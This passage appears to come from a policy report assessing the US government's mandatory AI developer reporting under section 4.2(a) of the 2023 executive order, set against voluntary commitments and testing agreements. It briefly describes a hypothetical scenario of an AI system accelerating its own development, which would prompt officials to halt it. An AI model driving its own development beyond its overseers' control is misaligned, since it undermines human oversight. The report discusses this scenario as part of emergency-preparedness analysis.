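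BIS had to keep the answers confidential, and with so few companies involved, an exact count might have helped competitors work out who was training what. That could explain the wide range, so the range does not prove that BIS knew little. But it is hard to cite the survey as a success for situational awareness, because someone who had never seen the answers could have produced the only figures BIS published.

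Officials have said more about how they might use such information than about how they have used it. In the proposed rule, BIS wrote that reports would help the government decide whether to stimulate the development of particular models or invest in countering dangerous capabilities. BIS did not mention asking a developer to delay a release.

At a budget hearing in June 2024, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, asked Raimondo why the Defense Production Act was an appropriate basis for the reports. She replied that AI, semiconductors, data centers and drones now mattered to defense as tanks and missiles did. *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024) quotes the exchange; it was published by the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group that opposed the reporting requirement. In the quoted answer, Raimondo gave no example of what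 the survey had found. This omission means little, because Obernolte was asking about legal authority and she could not have discussed a company's filing in public.

Buchanan spoke more freely after leaving office, telling the journalist Ezra Klein that the administration had been "building a foundation for something that was coming" but would not arrive during its time in office. Klein summarized Buchanan's position as saying that the administration had done very little to hold the technology back and had asked companies only to share safety data. Buchanan replied that officials need to understand a technology before they act on it. He cited export controls on chips and institutions such as the AI Safety Institute as examples of what the administration had done in the meantime.

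Buchanan's account fits the view that the reports placed little burden on companies and helped the government prepare. It does not support the stronger claim that the reports changed a decision in 2024. He had good reason to mention such a decision if he knew of one he could discuss, but he did not mention one in that answer.

### The filing system BIS proposed in September 2024

The proposed rule would have replaced the survey with regular filing and, more importantly, would have put the burden of coming forward on the companies. BIS would no longer have needed to guess who was planning a large training run. The duty covered any US company or individual, including research centers and the foreign branches of American companies. The procedure had five steps:

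1. On 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, a company emails BIS if it is conducting a training run above 10^26 operations, acquiring a large computing cluster, or planning to do either within the next six months.
2. BIS sends the company questions. These must cover training plans, security, custody of the weights and red-team results, but BIS can add others.
3. The company answers within 30 calendar days.
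4. If the notice or the answers are incomplete, the company has 14 days to correct them after BIS points this out. BIS can keep sending them back until they are complete.
5. If BIS wants an answer clarified, the company has seven days to respond, though it can ask for more time.

A company whose activity stopped would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop filing. Companies that had fully answered the January survey would have to report only changes since then.

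BIS also raised the networking threshold in the definition of a large cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would exclude some slower clusters. It dropped the order's condition that all the machines in a cluster be in one data center. It left models trained mainly on biological data to a separate survey.

The proposal set deadlines for companies at every stage but none for BIS, even for writing its questions. It did not require companies to wait for BIS before starting a run or releasing a model. The press release announcing the proposal said the information collected would be "vital for ensuring these technologies meet stringent standards for safety and reliability", but the proposal contained no such standards.

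### Two training runs under the proposed timetable

How early the government would have heard about a model depended on when the company made its plans. The table compares two hypothetical cases. Both assume that BIS sends its questions on the day it receives the notice, which is the fastest it could act.

| Event | Run decided at short notice | Run planned well ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Company decides on the run | 20 April | December of the previous year |
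| First notice due | 15 July | 15 January |
| First answers due | 14 August | 14 February |
| Training starts | May | 1 July |
| Company releases the model | 10 August | 10 December |

The company in the first case decides on its run five days after a filing date, so it can wait until 15 July to tell BIS. It may have finished training by then, though BIS would still hear about the run because it wanted notices to cover the quarter just ended as well as future plans. But the company's answers, including its red-team results, are not due until 14 August, four days after the release. If BIS returns those answers as incomplete and then asks for a clarification, the company could take until 4 September without missing a deadline.

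This schedule is tight but possible. If training took about five weeks, as it could on a cluster at the reporting limit, eleven of the sixteen weeks between decision and release would remain for preparation and testing. Most companies would plan such an expensive project further ahead, and BIS could have argued that a company that formally decided on 20 April must already have intended the run on 15 April. But a company racing its competitors might have moved this quickly, and officials would probably have wanted a warning most in that case.

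The system works much better in the second case. The notice of 15 January covers plans up to 15 July, so BIS learns of the run five and a half months before it starts. Quarterly filing with a six-month horizon would have given BIS three to six months' warning of any run planned far enough ahead. Officials could have used that time to ask how the company would protect the weights, or to arrange for government experts to test the model.

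However, BIS may hear about a training run early and still learn of the model's dangers late. Suppose the company in the second case finishes training in September and files its regular notice on 15 October. BIS sends questions at once, and the company answers by 14 November. If its red team discovers on 20 November that the model can help with a pathogen, the company's next regular notice is not due until 15 January, five weeks after the release. BIS could use its general powers to demand the result sooner, but it would need a reason to ask.

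The Future of Life Institute's proposal to make companies report unforeseen behavior within a week would have closed most of this gap. The institute's comment, *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), pointed out that important developments could happen within days, between quarterly reports. Under a one-week rule, BIS would have heard about the pathogen result by 27 November, almost two weeks before the release.

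Anthropic, by contrast, asked for reports only twice a year. If BIS had agreed and kept the April and October dates, the company in the first case would not have had to report its training run until 15 October, more than two months after customers started using the model.

No company filed under this timetable. BIS took comments until 11 October 2024, and Biden left office without issuing a final rule. Trump's general freeze on new regulations then paused the proposal, according to Robusto's *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next*, written in January 2025 for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Even if BIS had finalized the rule by the end of 2024, the first notices would have been due only five days before Trump revoked the order behind it.

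### How much work the reports involved

BIS estimated that companies would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year complying with the rule. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one employee's time. If only five companies had to file, it would be 1,000 hours each.

These are large numbers by the standards of BIS surveys. *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base*, a 2025 notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security, gives a total of about 308,000 hours for 28,000 respondents to the bureau's industrial surveys, or 11 hours each. An AI developer would have spent about thirty times as long as the average respondent. The cost would still have been trivial for a company that can afford a training run of 10^26 operations. Bullock went further and wrote that the rule required little more than "an e-mail or two"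 every few months, which fairly describes the notices but not the questionnaires that would follow them.

The developers' comments suggest that they found the requirement tolerable. Anthropic wanted less frequent reports, more time to answer questions, changes to some definitions, and assurances about how BIS would protect the answers. OpenAI asked BIS to collect only "standardized" information relevant to national security and to limit what it used the information for. According to Bullock, none of the leading developers objected to mandatory reporting itself.

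The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA 2024), a trade group, also wanted less frequent reporting and asked whether a company would have to keep filing for a cluster in continuous use. The strongest opposition came from outside the industry. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) called on BIS to withdraw the rule, arguing that it would deter innovation with "unnecessary red tape" and endanger trade secrets.

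The risk of exposing secrets was a more substantial concern than the paperwork. A file containing every leading developer's training plans, cluster locations and security measures would be an obvious target for foreign spies. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. It proposed that companies send the first notice by ordinary email, but said it would give them separate instructions for submitting their detailed answers.

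### What outsiders cannot check

Neither the Commerce Department nor BIS has published the number of companies that answered the January survey, a summary of their answers, or an audit of the program. No public document shows that a filing led to a government action, such as a request to delay a model, a warning to another agency, or a penalty for a late or false answer.

The Defense Production Act's confidentiality rule only partly explains this silence, because BIS's industrial surveys have usually led to long assessments. BIS could in principle have published something similar about frontier AI, with general findings on security or testing and no company names. With so few respondents, though, even general findings might have identified a company.

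Freedom of Information Act requests have not filled the gap. In November 2023, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation asked the government for records about its decision to use the DPA. It had received no response from the Commerce Department or NIST when it sued, on the day BIS sent out the survey (Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden's AI Overreach* (2024)). The companies' answers to the survey would have been much harder to obtain than these records, and SIIA still wanted BIS to clarify whether it would exempt those answers from such requests.

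The reports may still have had effects that the public record does not show. If an official had read about weak security at one company and phoned its chief executive, the call would have left no more public trace than doing nothing. Sceptics and defenders are both guessing about what happened inside BIS, but the defenders have the harder task because they claim that the reports had an effect.

Outsiders also cannot judge whether the answers were accurate. The companies tested their own models and described the results themselves. Chaudhry worried that they might leave out anomalous results or report averages that hid rare but serious failures. A model that refuses to help with a pathogen in 99 attempts out of 100 has a good average, but the remaining attempt may be enough for a determined user. Chaudhry therefore wanted BIS to collect raw data and anonymous profiles of the testers, including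 their expertise and any financial ties to the company.

He also proposed a confidential channel for employees to tell BIS about risks that their employer had missed or played down in its report. IAPS recommended a similar channel for employees and outside researchers. It also urged BIS to decide when to share safety-critical information with other agencies and organizations, and suggested that BIS might eventually act as a clearing house. This advice addressed a practical weakness in the system, since a warning about a pathogen is of limited use until it reaches experts who can assess it.

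BIS could have used its section 705 powers to check a suspicious answer, but it has not said whether it ever did so with an AI developer.

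## Comparison with what companies shared voluntarily

The sceptics' first claim is that the reports repeated what companies were already sharing. This is easier to check than most claims about the reporting requirement because, although the companies' answers are secret, the categories they had to cover and the main terms of the concurrent voluntary arrangements are public.

The claim looked plausible from the start. Blanchard pointed out to Henshall that almost all the companies the order could apply to were already working with the government. *Biden shocks Big Tech with an executive order* (Jones, 2023) reports that OpenAI thanked the administration for its leadership on the day of the signing. But "working with the government" could mean anything from attending meetings to handing over an unreleased model, so testing the claim requires comparing it with what the companies agreed to do.

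### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the first set of commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies followed in September and Apple joined in July 2024, making 16 in all. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments. Four overlap with section 4.2(a) and cover red-teaming, information sharing, the security of model weights, and public reports on new models. The other four concern rewards for finding flaws, the labeling of AI-generated content, research on social risks, and beneficial uses of AI.

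The information-sharing commitment is weaker than its title suggests. Companies agreed to "work toward" sharing information with each other and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. In practice, this meant setting up or joining a forum that "can facilitate" such sharing. No company promised to send a particular test result to a particular agency.

Companies also promised to publish reports on significant new models, usually called system cards or model cards, that included their safety evaluations. For tests of dangerous capabilities, they had to publish only what was responsible to disclose. This exception is sensible, since a detailed account of how a model helped someone grow a pathogen could help others do the same. But it allowed a company to leave its most alarming results out of the public report, and the commitments did not require it to give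 them to officials instead. Section 4.2(a) required companies to report those results to officials confidentially.

The companies promised to restrict model weights to staff who needed access, run a program to detect insider threats, and keep the weights in a secure environment. They did not promise to tell anyone how they were doing this. The commitments do not mention plans for future training runs or the location of computing clusters.

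The voluntary commitments went further than the order in one respect, because companies agreed to external as well as internal red-teaming of major releases, with help from independent experts. In a 2023 commentary for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, researcher Caleb Withers welcomed the emphasis on outside testing because there was no straightforward way to identify the full extent of a model's dangerous capabilities. When Biden signed the order three months after the commitments, his chief of staff, Jeff Zients, said that companies "can't grade their own homework", as quoted in Michigan Public's *Biden plans to step up government oversight of AI*. However, section 4.2(a) still largely allowed companies to evaluate their own models.

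The two arrangements also covered different models. The July commitments applied only to models more powerful overall than the industry frontier, which already included models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company that was catching up could therefore have released a model as capable as GPT-4 without a safety report and still have kept its commitment. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead covered models more powerful than the company's own best. That included a small developer's next flagship, which the order would have left out if it used less computation than the general threshold of 10^26 operations.

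The order required reporting on some subjects the commitments covered and on others that the companies had never promised to report on, so Roll Call's description of it as codifying the commitments is only partly right. The White House had called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations".

### Government testing by agreement

The best evidence for the sceptics comes from the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up within NIST after Biden's order. On 29 August 2024 it announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the agreements set out how the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

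By the end of October it had completed pre-release testing of a new advanced model, according to the US Department of Commerce.

Access to a model is generally more useful than a report for judging whether the model is dangerous. A report covers the questions that the company's testers thought to ask. Government testers with access can ask their own questions, repeat a suspicious result, and draw on classified knowledge about weapons that the company doesn't have. They can also study versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which developers frequently supplied, according to NIST's May 2026 announcement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Such versions give officials a better idea of what a thief could do with stolen weights.

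The government might not have been able to compel this kind of access. Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in *Kicking the Tires* that forcing a company to hand over a model "does not fit neatly into any DPA authorities". The government could cite the inspection power in section 705, but Congress wrote it mainly for records and premises. On this view, the access companies gave voluntarily was more useful than the reports, and the government probably could not have obtained it under the law used to require the reports.

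The testing also continued after the order ended in January 2025. Trump's administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that year and kept it running. In May 2026 the center announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said that it had renegotiated its earlier ones. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading models that had not been released. If OpenAI and Anthropic had cooperated only because of the compulsory survey, they had good reason to stop when the order ended, but more companies joined after that.

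Defenders of the requirement can answer that companies may volunteer to avoid compulsion. Ball and Frazier, who favor a voluntary system, make much the same point. They urge developers to accept two or three weeks of government testing before each release, arguing in part that a voluntary framework is the option "most likely to keep a mandatory one off the table". A new federal rule remained possible after Biden's order ended, and the institute itself grew out of that order. The history therefore shows that voluntary testing could survive without the reporting requirement, but not that it would have begun without any threat of regulation.

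### What an outside test can show

A 2026 test of Anthropic's Mythos model shows what outside testers can add. Anthropic had decided against a general release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and some people dismissed the decision as a publicity move. The UK AI Security Institute then tested the model and found that it could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability, according to Ball and Frazier. The same attack would take people about 20 hours.

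A test of this length measures whether a model can keep an operation going from one step to the next, which separate questions about hacking would not reveal. The result also came from a body with no interest in making Anthropic's product look powerful. An official with only the company's report would have shared the public's doubt about whether the danger was real or exaggerated.

This was a British test, and the American center's work has become harder to assess. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the center had stopped publishing its research by November 2026 and that members of Congress had been asking why since August. Officials may have learned just as much, since they can read results that the public cannot. But outsiders have to take the government's word that the voluntary tests produced useful information, much as they do with the BIS survey.

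Even a well-run test does not provide all the information that section 4.2(a) required. Testing can start only once a model exists, so it gives officials no notice of a training run that a company plans for next year. It also does not show how well the company protects its model weights, or whether another company is filling a data center with chips.

### How well companies kept their promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories on the 2023 commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the original wording, then searched each company's own published documents, such as system cards, research papers and security policies. On each indicator, a company received one point if they found enough evidence that it had done what it promised, and zero otherwise.

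The researchers counted only information available by 31 December 2024, three weeks before Trump revoked the order. Their results therefore show what companies had made public shortly before their obligation to report to BIS ended.

OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was 53%. The six highest-scoring companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, each with at least 60%. This pattern gives sceptics some support, because the low scorers included software firms such as Adobe and Salesforce, which were unlikely to train a model above 10^26 operations. The low average is therefore weak evidence about the developers that BIS most wanted to hear from.

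The results on weight security are harder for sceptics to dismiss. The average score was 17%, or eight of a possible 48 points across three indicators for each of the 16 companies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned all eight points. The other 11 companies scored zero, including Meta, one of the six leaders overall.

A company that scored zero may still have guarded its weights well. Wang and colleagues point out that companies may have good reasons to keep quiet about security, and that only the commitment on public reporting required them to publish anything. Some signatories hardly develop models and had few weights to protect. The study also could not detect private briefings to officials. But its results show that the government could have learned little about weight security from what companies published. A confidential report to BIS suits such information well because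 a company can describe its defenses to officials without revealing them to potential thieves.

The study also does not show whether the commitments changed anything, because a company may have scored well for work it would have done anyway. The same problem applies to the compulsory reports. Wang and colleagues recommended that future signatories publish an account of their actions six months after making a commitment, partly so that outsiders could see what had changed.

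Companies can also publish their accounts of a model's risks too late for people to read them before using it. The 2023 commitments require a report for each significant new model within their scope but set no deadline. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its model card in April. xAI, which never signed the commitments, released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card in August. BIS might not have done better, because the timetable it proposed in 2024 also allowed some answers to arrive after a release, but it could at least have punished a company that never answered.

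### Companies outside the agreements

Voluntary arrangements cover only the companies that choose to join. During the year the reporting requirement was in force, AISI announced agreements with only two developers, and those agreements overlapped with the requirement for less than five months. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon had signed the 2023 commitments but had no announced testing agreement with the institute. xAI had neither until May 2026. NIST did not name Meta or Amazon in either of its announcements.

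The reporting requirement applied to every company that met the thresholds, whether or not it was on good terms with the administration. This was in principle its greatest advantage over the voluntary system, but the only survey went to companies that BIS already knew about, which made the advantage smaller.

Companies can also leave voluntary arrangements. The August 2024 agreements were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*), so a developer that expected a test result it would dislike could have withheld the model without breaking the law. An executive who willfully refused to answer BIS, by contrast, risked prison.

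This difference matters most for a company with something to hide. Leaving the voluntary program entirely would have attracted attention, and officials might have treated it as a warning. A developer could more easily have stayed in the program but delayed access to one troublesome model, or provided it too late for thorough testing. It would still have had to disclose its own red-team results under the reporting requirement, although officials might never have discovered an omission.

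### The voluntary system in late 2026

The government's side of the voluntary system is fragile too. The testing center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets. ABC News reported that the government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, leaving the head of NIST as acting director.

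In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Some critics fear that political appointees could soften findings that the industry dislikes. Others think working closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. The government could therefore get better or worse at learning from companies' models even if companies keep handing them over.

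The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published it as of September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Without the text, outsiders cannot properly compare the framework with section 4.2(a).

Leaders of six companies signed a separate, public accord with Trump on 29 September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, agreed to adopt internal controls, hire an independent auditor to assess them, and set up a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* gives the accord's title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and reports that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed the 2023 commitments,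 are not among the six.

The sceptics' complaint about duplication also applies to this accord. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) noted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form or had previously promised to. The auditors' findings are meant for a committee of the company's board, and the four published steps do not include sending them to the government. An audit may improve safety more than a government report would if directors act on the findings, but it does little to keep officials informed.

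The accord originally had no deadlines. In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a first meeting of the board committee by 31 January 2027. They set no date for the auditors to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

Ten days after the signing, the administration's AI task force said that companies had a national security obligation to report security incidents involving their models, but it specified no penalties, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

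### Which items were duplicated

The table compares the information section 4.2(a) required with what the government could have obtained from each voluntary source. The columns on testing agreements are based on the terms NIST announced. By May 2026, these agreements covered OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

| Required by section 4.2(a) | White House commitments (16 companies, from July 2023) | AISI agreements (OpenAI and Anthropic, from August 2024) | Published system cards (varies by company) | CAISI agreements (five companies by May 2026) |
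|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans before training | No | No | No | No |
| Ownership and security of weights | Promise to protect weights, but not to report how | No | Little; 11 of 16 companies had published no adequate evidence on security by the end of 2024 | No |
| Red-team results | Partly; public reports could omit dangerous details | Mostly; the government could run its own tests | Partly; the company chose the timing and much of the detail | Mostly; tests included some unreleased models |
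| Location and power of computing clusters | No | No | No | No |
| Continuing legal duty | No; a promise without penalties | No; not legally binding | No federal duty | No; voluntary |

Red-team results were the only required item that companies also largely shared voluntarily, and only some companies did so. From August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic offered the government access to their major new models, which was better than a report. For other developers, and for all developers in the first seven months after BIS sent its survey, the only voluntary sources were public reports and whatever companies chose to tell officials privately.

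Both the order and the companies' promises covered weight security, but the promises did not give officials comparable information. None of the voluntary arrangements included reporting on training plans or computing clusters. Officials could have learned about some of these from press reports, or from executives who wanted help with electricity supplies or building permits, but such sources are incomplete and a company can choose what to mention. A promise does not legally oblige a company to keep reporting, though a company that always keeps its promises gives officials much the same information.

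The duplication claim is therefore weakest for the reports companies probably filed in 2024. The compulsory part of those reports probably dealt mainly with plans, security and hardware, which the voluntary arrangements barely covered. The claim would have become stronger as more models crossed the threshold and more developers agreed to government testing. By 2026, officials would have learned little from a revived reporting requirement about the dangerous abilities of a model that CAISI had already tested, but they could still have learned which models to expect next and where companies would train them.

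## Theory and studies of disclosure without power to intervene

The compulsory reports covered some things that companies did not share voluntarily, especially training plans and hardware. Since officials could not stop a model, reports to BIS could reduce risk only by changing the behavior of the company itself, officials who could persuade or warn, agencies that defend against attacks, or Congress.

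### Four routes from a report to lower risk

A company may change its behavior before any official reads its report. An executive who has to tell the government how the company guards its model weights may find the description embarrassing and pay for better security first. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues that a duty to report safety tests could discourage developers from rushing ahead at the expense of safety, partly because careless developers come under pressure to copy more careful ones if independent experts can check their safety claims.

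Reputational pressure works only if a company cares what the readers of its reports think. Confidential filing weakens that pressure because customers, investors and journalists never see the report. Officials still see it, and a developer has some reason to want their good opinion, since they buy AI systems and may later write rules for them.

The incentive can also discourage testing. A company can avoid reporting a bad result by fixing the model or by never running the test, since the order did not require testing. Kolt and colleagues warned that a legal duty to disclose results might deter some developers from testing rigorously. Confidentiality reduces this problem because a bad result harms the company less if only officials see it, but it also weakens the pressure to fix the danger. Nobody has measured which effect was larger in 2024.

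BIS officials can also try persuasion, for example by phoning the company after reading its report and asking for stronger filters or a month's delay. This works only if the report arrives before the release and the official who reads it understands it and is senior enough for the company to take the call seriously. Confidentiality hardly hinders private persuasion and may help it, since a company can back down without public embarrassment. But confidentiality weakens the threat of a public warning, which officials could issue only under the national-defense exception in section 705.

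Other agencies can prepare defenses while the company continues its work. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) lists many possible responses. If a model can help design pathogens, the government can ask DNA-synthesis companies to screen orders better. If it is good at hacking, agencies can use it to find and repair weaknesses in the electricity grid. Officials can also test similar models to see how widespread the ability is, or have intelligence agencies watch for foreign interest in it.

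These defenses take time. According to O'Brien and colleagues, they work only if attackers do not yet know about the ability or cannot get access to a model that has it. Defenders therefore benefit from keeping a report from the public but sharing it with other agencies and DNA-synthesis companies. A company that releases its model three weeks after reporting a danger leaves enough time to alert a few experts, but not to repair an electricity grid.

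Reports can also help legislators decide what to regulate. O'Brien and colleagues quote Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, who told Politico that being scared of frontier models was not enough for him to legislate and that he would need to know what harm a law was meant to stop. A documented case of a model helping amateurs with pathogens would have given him a specific example. But members of Congress need findings they can use in public argument, and BIS never published even an anonymous summary. Confidential filing probably weakens this use of reports most, because a member who learns of a danger in a closed briefing cannot cite it to persuade voters.

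### The LessWrong exchange about incentives

The 2025 LessWrong discussion under *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* was about the first of these effects, a company's own response to having to report. The essay's author, Jason Green-Lowe, was the sceptic, though he did not oppose reporting as such. He had been an advocate at the Center for AI Policy, work he describes in the series *An Activist View of AI Governance*, and the center had supported BIS's proposed rule in 2024. He wrote that it "would be nice" to require red-team results, but he objected that a company could report a risky model and release it anyway, so the order needed further policies behind it to make much difference.

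Another reader replied that Green-Lowe might be right about the order, but that it had made safety evaluations more visible at the companies and made people more willing to consider regulating the training of models as well as their release. The reader argued that making a company report bad things can strongly encourage it to reduce them, even without follow-up rules. Green-Lowe did not answer that argument. He said he could go on debating the order's merits, but that his real point was that seeking support from both parties does no harm.

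The two positions are compatible because Green-Lowe described what the order allowed a company to do, while his critic predicted what it would choose to do. A developer that was free to release a model might still fix several problems first because it did not want to put them in writing.

Green-Lowe's own essay gives his critic some support. He argued that executives gain more from an early release than they stand to lose if it goes wrong, and proposed requiring developers to consult at least one other party before deploying a billion-dollar model. He would have accepted several kinds of adviser, including a defense attorney employed by the company who would warn about expensive lawsuits. Such an attorney cannot overrule the chief executive, so Green-Lowe evidently believed that advice without a veto could improve a decision.

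But the attorney can point to a consequence the company would face, whereas a BIS official could not, and a company might reasonably have concluded that nothing would happen. The incentive argument therefore works only if a bad report has some consequence, even an informal one, such as losing a government contract or prompting stricter laws.

### Proposals for getting warnings to people who can act

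While the order was in force, several groups studied how to design a better reporting system. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) divided the problem into detecting a threat, escalating the information to senior officials, and responding in time. They found weaknesses in the government's preparations at each stage.

On detection, they pointed out that the order tied the reporting of dangers to test results, so a company did not have to alert anyone if its engineers noticed a worrying ability halfway through training but not in a formal safety test. They proposed that officials regularly interview researchers at the three to five leading developers, perhaps every month. Employees are often the first to notice such abilities, and an interviewer can ask about a rumor or a hesitation that would never appear in a written questionnaire. They also suggested a staffed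 hotline and inspectors based inside the companies, as the United States already has at nuclear plants.

The government can receive a warning and still fail to act on it. Wasil and colleagues imagined a junior official who receives an alarming report and does not know whom to tell, or who tells a superior with too little background to see the danger. The second failure is fairly plausible if the model's dangerous ability is speeding up AI research, because that sounds like good news. They recommended an emergency office with contact lists, regular drills, and "red lines" agreed in advance that would trigger a response.

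Their scenarios also show how much a response may depend on a power to halt. In one, an AI system starts accelerating its own development, and they say the government should stop the work and secure the weights within 48 hours. In another, national security officials have already had several briefings on AI and biological weapons but have little idea how to intervene. A company publishes its model's weights, and within months people find a cheap way around the safeguards. These scenarios are hypothetical, so they are not evidence about 2024, but they support the sceptics' view that good information is not enough.

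O'Brien and colleagues were more optimistic about acting without the power to intervene. After interviewing 66 experts, they proposed a system based on how security researchers report software flaws. "Finders", such as developers and outside testers, would send evidence of dangerous AI abilities to a central coordinator, preferably in government. The coordinator would sort the reports and pass serious ones to "defenders", the agencies and companies able to act on them.

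They illustrate this with a hypothetical model that turns out, partway through training, to be very good at attacking critical infrastructure:

1. The developer tells the coordinator, which passes the report to the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA.
2. CISA confirms the result and alerts the National Security Council, while the developer strengthens its security and restricts the model's use.
3. Federal agencies and the developer use the model to find weaknesses in infrastructure and repair them.
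4. A year later, a hostile country builds a similar model and attacks, with little effect.

This example illustrates the defenders' case well because nobody orders the company to stop. It also favors their case, because the developer finds the danger early and cooperates throughout. The incautious company in the scenario from Wasil and colleagues would have published its weights before the repairs began.

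BIS had only part of what this system requires. O'Brien and colleagues thought it was not well placed to share section 705 information among agencies on the necessary scale. They also found that people outside government had several reasons not to report what they knew. Companies feared leaks, and their employees lacked whistleblower protection. A tester who got a model to work out nuclear secrets might break the law by receiving the answer. The order could overcome a company's reluctance to answer BIS, but it did not help independent researchers report what they found.

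Kolt and colleagues focused on what the reports should contain and who should read them. They wanted recipients to have strong information security, technical expertise, independence, and the resources and authority to act on what they learned. For biological risks, their suggested report covers the size and skills of the red team, its methods, and how much the model adds to what people can already do without AI. These details would let an official tell whether two companies that reported "little help" with a pathogen had tested equally thoroughly. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) also argued that reporting duties should be quite specific, and that regulators were capable of writing them that way.

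They also suggested reciprocity, in which developers that contribute safety information receive some of what others contribute. If one company discovered a way to defeat the filters on its model, its competitors could check their own filters for the same weakness. Commercial secrets would go only to the government. BIS's system had no equivalent, so a discovery at one company would not ordinarily have helped another.

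More recent work often focuses on incidents, meaning harms and near misses, often after a model's release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended combining reports from developers and users, which can reveal patterns that no single company would see. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) argued that companies may track failures internally but have little motive to share them with outsiders unless the law requires or rewards it. That argument supports compulsory reporting in principle, but it is based on incentives rather than measurements of what companies did.

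Reporting speed is a common concern. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposed deadlines ranging from 24 hours for the most severe incidents to 15 days for the mildest. BIS's proposed rule would have given companies 30 days to answer a questionnaire, twice the longest of these deadlines.

Governments have been slow to take up such ideas. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), which leaves out the United States and China, examined 105 records on serious incident reporting. Only 27 were provisions that required or recommended some form of reporting, and the other 78 were confirmed cases where no provision was found. Australia and the United Kingdom each had more than 40 AI governance provisions, but only two on incident reporting.

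*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) applies a stricter test than the existence of a reporting law. Its criteria include formal arrangements for sharing information between institutions and published records showing that officials received or handled specific incidents. The 2024 program would not have met the criterion for published records.

### Evidence from pollution and mine safety

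These proposals explain how reporting could work, but they do not measure its effects. Measurements have to come from older industries. *Full Disclosure* (2007), a book about disclosure laws, uses the term "targeted transparency" for policies meant to push organizations to improve by making them publish information. Its examples include nutrition labels and school report cards.

The closest well-studied parallel to section 4.2(a) is the US Toxics Release Inventory. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Factories above set thresholds for size and chemical use must report how much of each listed chemical they release into the air, water and land each year. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures. The inventory itself doesn't limit pollution, so a factory can accurately report a very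 large release and repeat it the following year without breaking the inventory's rules.

Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by roughly 45% over about a decade. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the EPA first published the data. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose share prices fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries, as Green-Lowe's critic would have predicted.

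Researchers disagree about how much of the fall the inventory caused. Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, and the EPA ran a voluntary program to reduce releases of some of the same chemicals. The companies whose share prices fell most may also have been under the most pressure from regulators, or have been able to cut releases most cheaply.

Some of the improvement may not have happened. A factory that drops below the chemical-use threshold can stop reporting, which looks in the data like a fall to zero. Lori Bennear, in *What Do We Really Know?* (2008), estimated that this could account for up to 40% of the apparent decline in Massachusetts. AI developers could likewise have avoided reporting by staying below the threshold of 10^26 operations.

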